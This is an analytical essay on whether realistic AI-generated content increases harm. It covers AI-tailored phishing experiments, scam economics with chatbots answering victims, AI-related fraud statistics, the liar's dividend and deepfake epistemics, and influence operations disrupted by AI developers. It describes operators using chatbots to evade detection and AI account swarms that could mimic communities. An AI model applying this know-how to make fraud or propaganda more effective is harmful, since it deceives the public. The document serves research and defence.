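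The team anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to a random sample of the people who did have information online. Comparing only people of this kind gives a smaller effect:

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a human | 283 | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by AI | 264 | 6.8% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a human | 99 | 24.2% |

(These percentages are shares of the emails delivered. Some of the published ones are shares of the emails sent, so they differ slightly.)

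AI personalisation raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that of the two generic emails combined, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Having AI write the generic email made no clear difference, but the two generic emails covered different topics, so this isn't a pure test of authorship. Both were also competently written. Sending the same message with and without clumsy English would better show how much polish matters.

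The researcher used the same information as the AI but got more than twice as many clicks, which shows that personalisation takes more than adding details. More information didn't help the AI. Among the third of people with the most information online, 6.3% clicked the link in its emails, barely more than the 5.5% for generic emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased long profiles more loosely, so its emails were less closely based on the facts about the person.

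AI may have caught up since then. For privacy reasons, the team used small models that ran on its own computers, and in an informal trial ChatGPT produced better profiles. The employees also knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful.

To find out which details help, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that used increasing amounts of information about their jobs. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails that mentioned only their workplace and 43.0% of those that mentioned a colleague and a shared project. They knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, so these percentages don't predict real clicks, but their explanations are useful.

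People found details that matched their daily work convincing, and wrong or vague details suspicious. One participant noticed a mention of lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Polish sometimes backfired because people called stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" a sign of a scam. Comments about the use of email were almost all negative, usually because people expected a real colleague to phone or use a chat program. A fluent email can therefore still be a poor imitation of how a particular office communicates.

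*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly reports that readers were less suspicious of AI-written emails that were more personal and had a more credible sender. For text, then, resembling a message the recipient might expect seems to matter more than flawless prose.

### When a crude story pays better

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2012 that some fraudsters don't want people to find their fakes convincing. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, he tried to explain why scammers tell a story that so many people recognise as a scam.

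Sending a million emails takes very little work, but someone has to answer the replies. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that dealing with people who respond, then recognise the scam and drop out without paying, takes the most work. A ridiculous story puts most of them off at the start, so those who still reply are the most likely to pay.

In a hypothetical example, a scammer sends the same number of emails whether the story is far-fetched or believable, and each victim loses $2,000.

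| | Far-fetched story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 20 |
| Profit if each reply costs $50 to handle | $15,000 | −$60,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $19,900 | $38,000 |

The believable story finds twice as many victims, but the scammer has to handle 1,900 more replies to get an extra $20,000. It is worth using only if handling a reply costs less than

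$20,000 ÷ 1,900 ≈ $10.50.

A chatbot can spend days exchanging messages with everyone who replies to a scam for far less than it would cost to have a person do it, which removes much of the reason to send crude messages. It could also make new groups of people worth targeting. Herley calculates that when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall by a factor of 1,000, because so much effort goes into people who never pay. If that effort costs almost nothing, scammers can afford to look for much rarer victims.

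This is a theoretical argument, not a finding about what scammers do. Scammers also face difficulties besides the labour of talking to targets. Someone has to collect and move the money, and sceptics who reply may report the scam, which can lead a bank or platform to close the accounts the scam relies on. If that risk is high, putting sceptics off early remains useful even when conversation takes no labour.

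Herley's argument is mainly about the plausibility of the story, and a story about West African riches can be far-fetched even in perfect English. Poor spelling or an obvious deepfake might filter people in the same way. But the argument doesn't apply to frauds like those against Arup and Fideuram, because the criminals had already chosen someone who could make large payments and gained nothing by putting that person off.

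### How much of the money involves AI

Official statistics roughly indicate how much fraud involves AI, but not how much AI caused. In 2025, Americans reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 26% more than the year before. PPC Land reports that the center counted AI-related losses separately for the first time, attributing $893 million to schemes that referred to AI. Those schemes accounted for 4.3% of the losses and 2.2% of the complaints.

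The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. AI didn't necessarily cause the difference. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to take large sums with or without AI.

The 4.3% could be too high or too low. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that the count covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, so it could include a victim who lost money to a bogus AI company without ever encountering a deepfake. But people can't report a cloned voice or a chatbot they didn't notice, so the most realistic fakes are the most likely to be missing. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Many victims also never report fraud, and AARP says reported losses are probably only a fraction of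 the total.

The most relevant figures for cases like Arup are those for business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to get a company to pay them. The FBI's IC3 puts these losses at $3 billion. All AI-related losses outside investment scams came to about $261 million. Even if all of that came from business email compromise, complaints that didn't mention AI would account for more than 90% of its losses.

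Some of those victims must have read AI-written emails or heard cloned voices without knowing it. But unless those cases make up most of the total, criminals still take far more from companies through ordinary impersonation than through deepfakes.

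## Do realistic fakes make people doubt genuine recordings?

Realistic fakes could also do harm by making people reject the truth. Suppose the finance minister really did promise the bankers a pension cut, and a waiter filmed her. If convincing deepfakes are common, she can claim the video is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

In experiments, politicians who falsely called a scandal fake won back some support, but mostly when people had only read about the scandal. Calling a video fake rarely worked. General warnings about deepfakes made people doubt genuine videos. But these experiments varied what people heard about deepfakes, not how realistic the deepfakes were, so it is still unclear how much doubt realism itself creates.

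### How much information a video carries

The philosopher Don Fallis made the best-known argument that deepfakes threaten knowledge even if they fool nobody. People need some sources they can trust without much checking, and Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing* that a video is often the next best thing to seeing an event in person. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports his view that we trust video partly because faking it has been slow and expensive.

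In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis draws on Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing how probable the event is. A monkey's alarm call carries information about leopards because monkeys make it more often when a leopard is near. The call would carry less information if they also often made it when no leopard was near. Fallis argues that deepfakes similarly reduce the information that all videos carry, including genuine ones.

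Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the loss could be:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that the minister made the promise, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a convincing video is 50 times more likely to appear if she made the promise than if she didn't, the odds become 50 to 9, or about 85%. If convincing fakes cut the ratio to 2, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%.

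The ratio can fall because fakes become more realistic or because they become more common. Suppose a genuine recording has a 50% chance of reaching voters if the minister made the promise. If she didn't, voters see a convincing video only when someone makes a fake that passes as genuine.

| Chance that someone fakes the promise | Share of fakes that pass as genuine | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a convincing video |
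|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Half | 50 | 85% |
| 2% | All | 25 | 74% |
| 25% | Half | 4 | 31% |
| 25% | All | 2 | 18% |

In this invented example, perfect realism alone lowers belief by 11 points, while making fakes more common lowers it by 54. Realism would matter more if earlier fakes had been so crude that hardly any passed as genuine. It could also matter indirectly, if better tools led more people to make fakes.

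The same arithmetic limits what fakers can achieve. Viewers who can't tell a convincing fake from a genuine video have to treat both alike, so as realistic fakes become more common, each one persuades a sensible audience less. A fake that passes as genuine raises belief in the promise by 75 points in the top row but by only 8 in the bottom row. Fakers therefore gain most while fakes are rare, or while the audience doesn't realise how common they are. Many people may still underestimate how common fakes are, since most of those who saw a deepfake in the Utah study of the housing measure thought it was real.

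Fallis's worry also applies to people who watch a genuine video and believe it. *Real Fakes*, a paper on the epistemology of online misinformation, discusses how fakes can undermine knowledge without changing anyone's true beliefs. If half of all similar videos were fake, someone who believed a genuine one would be right partly by luck.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Recordings can also influence people who never see them. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes recordings as a backstop for testimony, or what people tell one another. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, but he resigned within weeks of having to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

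Rini thinks the deterrent effect matters more. People have a reason to describe public events honestly and carefully if anyone nearby might have recorded them. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. When Trump admitted that he had none, many observers found Comey more credible. Comey knew about Nixon's tapes, so he had presumably chosen his words carefully in case a recording existed.

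Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", in which someone dismisses an important recording as a deepfake and the public can't tell whether it is one. People might eventually treat recordings like paintings, which are only as reliable as whoever made them, and liars would then have less to fear.

One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, and nothing like this has happened. Rini replies that recordings feel more like reality than photographs do, so losing faith in them would be more disturbing. A deepfake maker can also answer a challenge by generating a second recording of the same event. Today, a second recording strongly supports the first, but it adds very little if one person can generate both.

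A crisis of this kind has already occurred without good deepfakes. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some of his opponents said the video was a deepfake and that he was dead. It was probably genuine, since he later reappeared in public, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Deepfakes were often visibly flawed at the time, but people only had to have heard of them to doubt the video.

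### Why source and context still matter

In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Sorell (2022) argues that deepfakes have no special power to destroy knowledge. He argues, against Fallis, that fakes do no damage merely by existing. A thousand deepfakes of a minor Moldovan television actor make no difference to someone in London who has never heard of the actor. Nor does an openly labelled reconstruction of Franklin Roosevelt at a wartime meeting make viewers worse informed about him. Under Bayes' rule, how strongly a recording supports the event it shows depends on how likely it is that someone faked that event and got the fake to this viewer.

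Context can also make a recording more believable than its quality would suggest. Sorell gives the example of a secret recording in which the film producer Harvey Weinstein appeared to admit groping a woman. The sound was poor, but listeners expect that from a hidden microphone, so the flaws made the recording more credible.

Sorell argues, against Rini, that recordings have little influence on everyday honesty. A man in a bar who tells a casual acquaintance that he is at the office isn't worried about cameras. Recordings matter mainly when people already dispute what happened, as in a trial or a journalistic investigation.

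Sorell also doubts that the Nixon case could happen again, with or without deepfakes. In 1974, most Americans followed the same few news sources, so one tape could change many minds at once. On 6 January 2021, people watched the attack on the US Capitol on live television, and millions of Trump's supporters still denied or explained away what had happened. Sorell asks how much more harm deepfakes could do if people can already reject live footage.

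This is a good reason to expect little further damage among committed partisans. Barari and colleagues likewise found that people doubted scandals about their own party regardless of the supporting evidence. But this reasoning doesn't apply to people who would have accepted the footage, or to courts and newsrooms that need recordings to settle disputes. The video of the minister might matter most to voters who don't much care which party she belongs to.

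Other philosophers also think the danger is exaggerated. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) compares video with signals between animals and concludes that deepfakes may increase false alarms and still pose a negligible threat. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that people who predict catastrophe misunderstand how recordings give us knowledge. It argues that recordings do this partly because people follow norms about how to make and share them, and that those norms can survive more realistic fakes.

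A reliable source could restore much of a video's value as evidence. Suppose a broadcaster would air 80% of the genuine recordings of the promise that it received, but only 4% of the convincing fakes, because its reporters call the venue and look for other witnesses. A video it aired would then be 20 times stronger evidence of the promise than the same video on an anonymous account. The video would raise belief to 18% on the anonymous account, where the ratio is 2, and to 82% on the broadcaster's news programme, where the ratio is 40.

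This helps only voters who trust the broadcaster, and only after its reporters have had time to check. People like the waiter, who have a genuine recording but no reputation to support it, would therefore bear most of the loss.

### Politicians who call real scandals fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether a denial like the minister's would work. In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a false denial written by the researchers. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group got no response from the politician.

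Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, presented the scandals either as a video or as its transcript. The table shows how much each denial increased support for the politician, in standard deviations.

| Denial | Scandal in text, 2021 and 2022 | Scandal on video, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 and 0.24 | No significant effect in either |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 and 0.21 | No significant effect, then 0.14 |

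When a scandal was reported in text, denying it increased support for the politician enough to matter. In 2021, about 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one of two denials. Support rose even among people from the opposing party.

Schiff and colleagues had expected denials to work less well against video, because people think video is harder to fake. But the denials were also worded differently. Politicians in the text version said the story was false, while those in the video version said the video was a deepfake, which is harder to believe because it means someone went to the trouble of making one.

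Only one denial worked against video, and it did so in the later experiment. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021, so greater awareness may have made the denial more plausible. But the later experiment also used a different pool of participants and ran just after the midterm elections, when blaming opponents may work better. Greater awareness also can't easily explain why the other denial still failed.

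Deepfakes may also add little to what lying politicians could always gain from a plain denial. In another of their experiments, which used only text, Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation increased support by 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

All of this evidence dates from 2022 or earlier. Denying a video worked poorly because people thought video was hard to fake, which is less true now. The same excuse might work better for the minister today, but researchers would need to repeat the study to measure how much better.

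Public figures and their supporters have tried to cast doubt on genuine recordings by suggesting that they are AI-generated. In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. In September 2025, Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although White House staff had already said it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

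People who aren't protecting a politician also falsely call recordings fake. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by faking a video of them vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine, found that much of the misinformation in them came from people calling genuine media fake. Since the researchers collected only tweets about deepfakes, the study can't show how often people doubt genuine war footage in general.

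### Warnings that make people doubt genuine videos

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that a simple warning about deepfakes didn't help people tell real videos from fake ones. In the first experiment, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Some saw the actor's real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, but the warning didn't mention the video itself.

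The warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell real recordings from fake ones. People who saw the deepfake were 0.5 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to call it a deepfake when they had been warned. The effect was at least as large for people who saw the genuine recording, at 0.73 points.

The second experiment used only genuine footage. It showed Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, the warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said that he had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

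These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary news story about deepfakes. The warning appeared directly above the video, so people could reasonably have taken it as a hint that the video was fake. People usually see news stories days or weeks before they see a relevant clip. Ternovski and colleagues also chose footage that would surprise people, and viewers would have less reason to doubt a video of a politician saying something expected. On the other hand, people hear about deepfakes many times, which could increase their doubt.

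Other ways of informing people may work better. In the Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. The value of such training also depends on how it affects trust in genuine clips.

### Uncertainty and trust in news

A fake might also leave people unsure what to believe and less willing to trust the news. Vaccari and Chadwick tested this in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) with 2,005 British adults and a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump. Some participants saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is speaking, while others saw a 4-second or 26-second excerpt without the reveal.

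The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by the insulting name. According to figures in Sorell's paper, only about 15% to 17% of each group said he had. But 35% to 37% of those who saw an excerpt said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Vaccari and Chadwick also found that uncertain participants had less trust in news on social media, and concluded that the uncertainty had reduced their trust. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, they warn of a spiral in which distrust makes people cynical and cynical people take less care over what they share.

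The first step is well supported because the researchers randomly assigned the versions. They could not randomly assign uncertainty, so the second step is less well supported. People who already distrusted social media may have been more willing to say that they didn't know. "Don't know" is also a sensible answer when asked whether Obama has ever said a particular thing. Nobody judged a genuine video, so the experiment doesn't show that the deepfake made people doubt real ones.

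Schiff and colleagues found that a single false denial did not significantly reduce trust in the media, compared with a politician staying silent. Trust was already low. In the groups that read no denial, 28% and 33% said they trusted the media in two experiments in 2021, and 23% did in both experiments in November 2022. The samples differed, so this may not be a real decline. Even if it is, realistic fakes are an unlikely explanation, because few people had used generative AI by then. A fall in trust since then would be just as hard to interpret, because politicians' attacks on journalists and growing partisanship could also cause one.

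### Realism or talk about deepfakes

None of these experiments varied the realism of a fake and then measured trust in a genuine recording. Ternovski and colleagues varied a warning, and Schiff and colleagues varied a politician's excuse. Vaccari and Chadwick varied whether people learned that a video was fake, but the deepfake stayed the same.

Realistic fakes can't create much doubt unless people talk about them. Someone who sees a perfect deepfake and never learns that it was fake has no new reason to distrust video. In the experiments by Groh and colleagues, people who saw more fakes but weren't told which items were fake did not become more suspicious. Talk of fakes can create doubt even without much realism, as the accusation in Gabon did.

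But the two probably reinforce each other. The minister's excuse would sound absurd if every deepfake had a blurred jaw and a robotic voice. Her supporters might still accept it, but other voters could see that the waiter's video had neither flaw. Once fakes lack these flaws too, voters can no longer use them to tell that a video is genuine. The Utah team's viewers may already be in this position, since they could not tell the deepfakes from the genuine videos.

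An experiment could separate the two causes by showing one group several crude deepfakes and another group several near-perfect ones, then telling both groups that everything they had seen was fake. A week later, both would watch a genuine video of a political scandal, with or without a denial from the politician involved. Both groups would have been told the same things about deepfakes, so any extra doubt in the second group would come from having seen more realistic ones.

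## How much does frontier AI add to influence operations?

An influence operation is an organised, covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour, often by a state or a hired firm. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one from Iran whose operators invented seven Western journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", used an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper to warn Americans about the war with Iran.

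The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they got almost 100 articles published, at least 21 of them in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. If he is right, realistic language helped the operators get past editors and reach those outlets' readers.

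Realism can't explain every placement, though. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand. The total also includes syndicated copies, so the operators probably fooled far fewer than 100 editors. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026) notes that the Iranian personas closely resembled "Alice Donovan", a journalist invented for a Russian campaign in 2017, years before ChatGPT. Nobody sent editors the unpolished articles, so we don't know how many they would have accepted.

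That missing comparison is needed to measure uplift, meaning what an actor achieves with an AI system beyond what the same actor would achieve with existing tools. The evidence so far suggests that AI saves operators a lot of work and helps them write in foreign languages, but seldom brings them a larger audience. The Iranian articles may be an exception.

### What AI changes at each step

AI helps with some tasks in an influence operation more than others. The table gives a rough judgement for each task, based on the cases below and the experiments in earlier sections.

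| Task | Quality | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personas | Some gain | Lower | Larger if someone vets the author |
| Writing | Little gain for fluent writers | Much lower | Larger if an editor has to accept it |
| Translation | Large gain | Much lower | Opens up new countries |
| Images and video | Large gain | Much lower | Little sign of a gain so far |
| Distribution | Little gain | Somewhat lower | Little sign of a gain so far |
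| Conversation | Large gain in experiments | Much lower | Unknown |

One fake think tank shows how operators can run most of an influence operation without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name.

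Copied scholarship is like a miscaptioned video. The text is genuine and only the source is false, so AI could hardly make it more realistic. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site.

AI's advantage is easiest to see in translation. One article on the site called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian, so a machine translator had probably left the word untranslated. A linked Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A current chatbot would be unlikely to make either mistake. The operators also told ChatGPT to hide any sign in their posts that they were Russian.

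AI can also help operators pass as locals. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign against American data centres whose operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. But fluent posts do little if nobody sees them. The campaign drew on real worries about energy prices, yet OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

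The same was true of video in an operation called Stop News. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, which ranged from 87 to 63,300 views each. OpenAI found no sign that other people had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

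AI may be starting to take over some of the distribution. Anthropic (2025) described a commercial operation that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or reshare real users' posts. This saves staff time and could make the accounts' behaviour look more natural, but it doesn't give them followers.

### How far the operations spread

OpenAI rates the impact of operations using the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale has six categories and ranks an operation by how far its material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

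| Category | How far the material has spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the original community | False claims on X that ChatGPT had leaked user data |
| 2 | Several platforms with no real spread, or several communities on one platform | Comments from the Iranian operators |
| 3 | Real audiences on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
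| 4 | Media outlets beyond social media | The Iranian operators' articles |
| 5 | A celebrity or other prominent figure amplifies it | A Russian hoax about Ukraine |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

The Iranian operation offers a useful comparison because the same people used the same AI system to write both articles and batches of social media comments. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the comments drew little engagement. The articles spread further because established outlets carried them. Distribution was the obvious difference, though the longer articles may also have been better propaganda than the short comments.

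Fake accounts often get no engagement from real users. In a Chinese operation called Nine-emdash Line, OpenAI found that the only replies or reposts a message received often came from other accounts in the same network. OpenAI also found no genuine account with a large following that had spread a false story about leaked ChatGPT data.

The operation that spread furthest used AI mostly for paperwork. Its Russian operators had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make campaign material. They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its staff didn't know they were working for Russians, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

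These operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR found a Peruvian news report that one school had held such an event. The Polish press then covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

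This hoax worked much like the fraud cases. Schools are used to instructions from the education authority, so a plausible sender mattered more than anything a better language model could have added. Once a school had held the event, the pictures and news reports of it were genuine, so the Russians got realistic footage without faking any.

The Breakout Scale doesn't measure how many people saw a piece of content or whether they believed it. A column read by 200 people in a small newspaper can rank above a video that a million people watch within one online community. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that isn't how many people read the articles.

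The scale also makes one of OpenAI's conclusions partly circular. OpenAI finds that, among the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is probably true, but an operation earns a 4 by getting into mainstream media, so the ratings alone can't show that media placement leads to more readers.

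### What the threat reports can't see

Other developers publish similar reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described how hackers and propagandists were using AI to work faster. According to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*, the report concluded that neither group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities". A passage reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, apparently from the same report, adds that Google had not seen anyone successfully automate influence campaigns. People had asked Google's model, Gemini, for articles and images, but Google had not found the results in circulation.

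By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had changed its language and was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. A summary in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* mentions efforts to "fabricate digital consensus using synthetic media". Much of that report concerns hacking, so the phrase "industrial-scale" is weak evidence about propaganda. The reported efforts to fabricate consensus also may not have succeeded.

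Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and other misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It judges AI's contribution by gains in speed, scale and depth. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Frontier AI means the most capable models available. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of Anthropic's cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The public record therefore mostly covers what propagandists did with weaker models. The absence of the strongest models could mean that they are better protected, that propagandists don't need them, or that propagandists who use them are harder to catch.

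All these reports share some blind spots:

- **Other models.** A company can watch only its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, leaving no record for a developer to find.
- **Skilled operators.** Detected operations are probably clumsier than undetected ones. Linvill said the Russians' habit of writing their office reports with ChatGPT helped get them caught, which means that AI also cost them something.
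- **The audience.** OpenAI can see the prompts but usually has to estimate from outside who read the result. Social media platforms know how many people saw a post but not how its author wrote it.
- **The truth of operators' claims.** Propagandists exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI found that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The companies can also overestimate or underestimate an operation's audience. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government's agency on foreign interference and others later found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in the sites to add material without permission, so OpenAI lowered the rating.

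Developers also have a commercial interest in these reports, because they want to show that they catch misuse and that their products do little harm. The bigger problem is that each report describes an operation only as it happened, with AI, and developers can't observe how the same operation would have gone without it.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues came closest to that comparison. They could date when DCWeekly, the Russian-linked site described earlier, began using GPT-3, so they could compare its output before and after.

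Besides more than doubling its output with no clear loss of persuasiveness, the site began to cover a wider range of topics.

The range of topics DCWeekly covered may have mattered as much as the number of articles it published. A site that publishes attacks on Ukraine looks less like propaganda and more like a newspaper if it also covers crime, business and sport. DCWeekly got this range by using AI to rewrite other outlets' stories, which made the site as a whole more realistic rather than any individual article.

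A comparison over time can't rule out other causes. The owners might have expanded the site anyway, or the news might have given them more to write about. The study measured what the site published, but not how many people read it. If the same readers divided their time among more articles, the site would have gained nothing.

One false story that DCWeekly helped spread, in late 2023, did reach a wide audience. It claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two luxury yachts with American aid, and members of the US Congress repeated it. Most of its audience came through politicians and large social media accounts that already opposed aid to Ukraine, and a better-written article would not have helped without them.

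### Fifty people or nine hundred

Reach usually matters more than realism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crude item about the finance minister's secret promise turns 1% of its viewers against her, and a realistic version turns 1.5%. A gap that large would overstate the advantage of realism, given how small the differences were in the experiments on polish.

| Version | Viewers | Share moved | People moved | Added |
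|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | |
| Realistic | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 | 50 |
| Crude, with ten times the audience | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 900 |

Making the item 50% more persuasive would have the same effect as reaching 50% more viewers, or 5,000 more people. A single share from a popular account could bring in more than that.

But realism sometimes increases reach, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose the propagandist instead writes an article about the promise and offers it to 50 small outlets, each of which would bring it 10,000 readers. Editors accept a clumsy article 1% of the time and a polished one 10% of the time. On average, the clumsy article will appear in 0.5 outlets and reach 5,000 readers, while the polished one will appear in five and reach 50,000.

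If a clumsy article reaches 5,000 readers and a polished one reaches 50,000, and each persuades 1% of its readers on average, the clumsy article persuades 50 people and the polished one 500. Realism adds 450 people by increasing the audience, without making readers easier to persuade. If the polished article instead persuades 1.5% of its readers, the total rises to 750. The same increase in persuasiveness would add only 25 people with the clumsy article's audience.

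The Iranian operation may have worked this way. The same would apply to other gatekeepers who judge by quality, such as moderators who remove suspicious accounts or journalists deciding whether to trust a source. Realism doesn't help where nobody checks, as on Daily Kos, or where the gatekeeper phones the author.

Sharing can have a similar effect. If every 100 viewers of an item bring in 80 more, and each later group does the same, an initial audience of 10,000 grows to

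10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50,000.

If a more realistic version raised that number from 80 to 90, the audience would be 100,000. A small increase in sharing could therefore matter more than a large increase in persuasion. But the two studies of sharing described earlier had conflicting results on whether realism increases it.

Operators can also use the money AI saves them to reach more people. If an operator splits $10,000 evenly between writing and advertisements, and AI cuts the writing bill by 90%, the $4,500 saved nearly doubles the advertising budget. This is probably a more dependable benefit than better prose, as long as a platform accepts the advertisements and leaves them up.

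### Can AI create its own audience?

Researchers disagree about how much generative AI will change influence operations. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about its effect on misinformation are overblown. People can already find far more misinformation than they want, so producing more needn't lead anyone to read more. Most people follow mainstream sources, and heavy consumers of misinformation are a small group who seek it out because it suits their views. Better quality would add little, because propagandists could already make more convincing fakes but mostly found that simple ones served their purpose.

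Some of the best evidence for their view comes from the Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked Americans' survey answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But they couldn't randomly assign exposure, and their survey could have missed a small effect.

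Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues think past influence operations are a poor guide to future ones. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), they warn of large groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier conversations, coordinate with one another and adjust to what gets a response. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same messages and were easy to spot. A swarm could join a real community, behave like its members for months, and then make an unusual opinion seem common.

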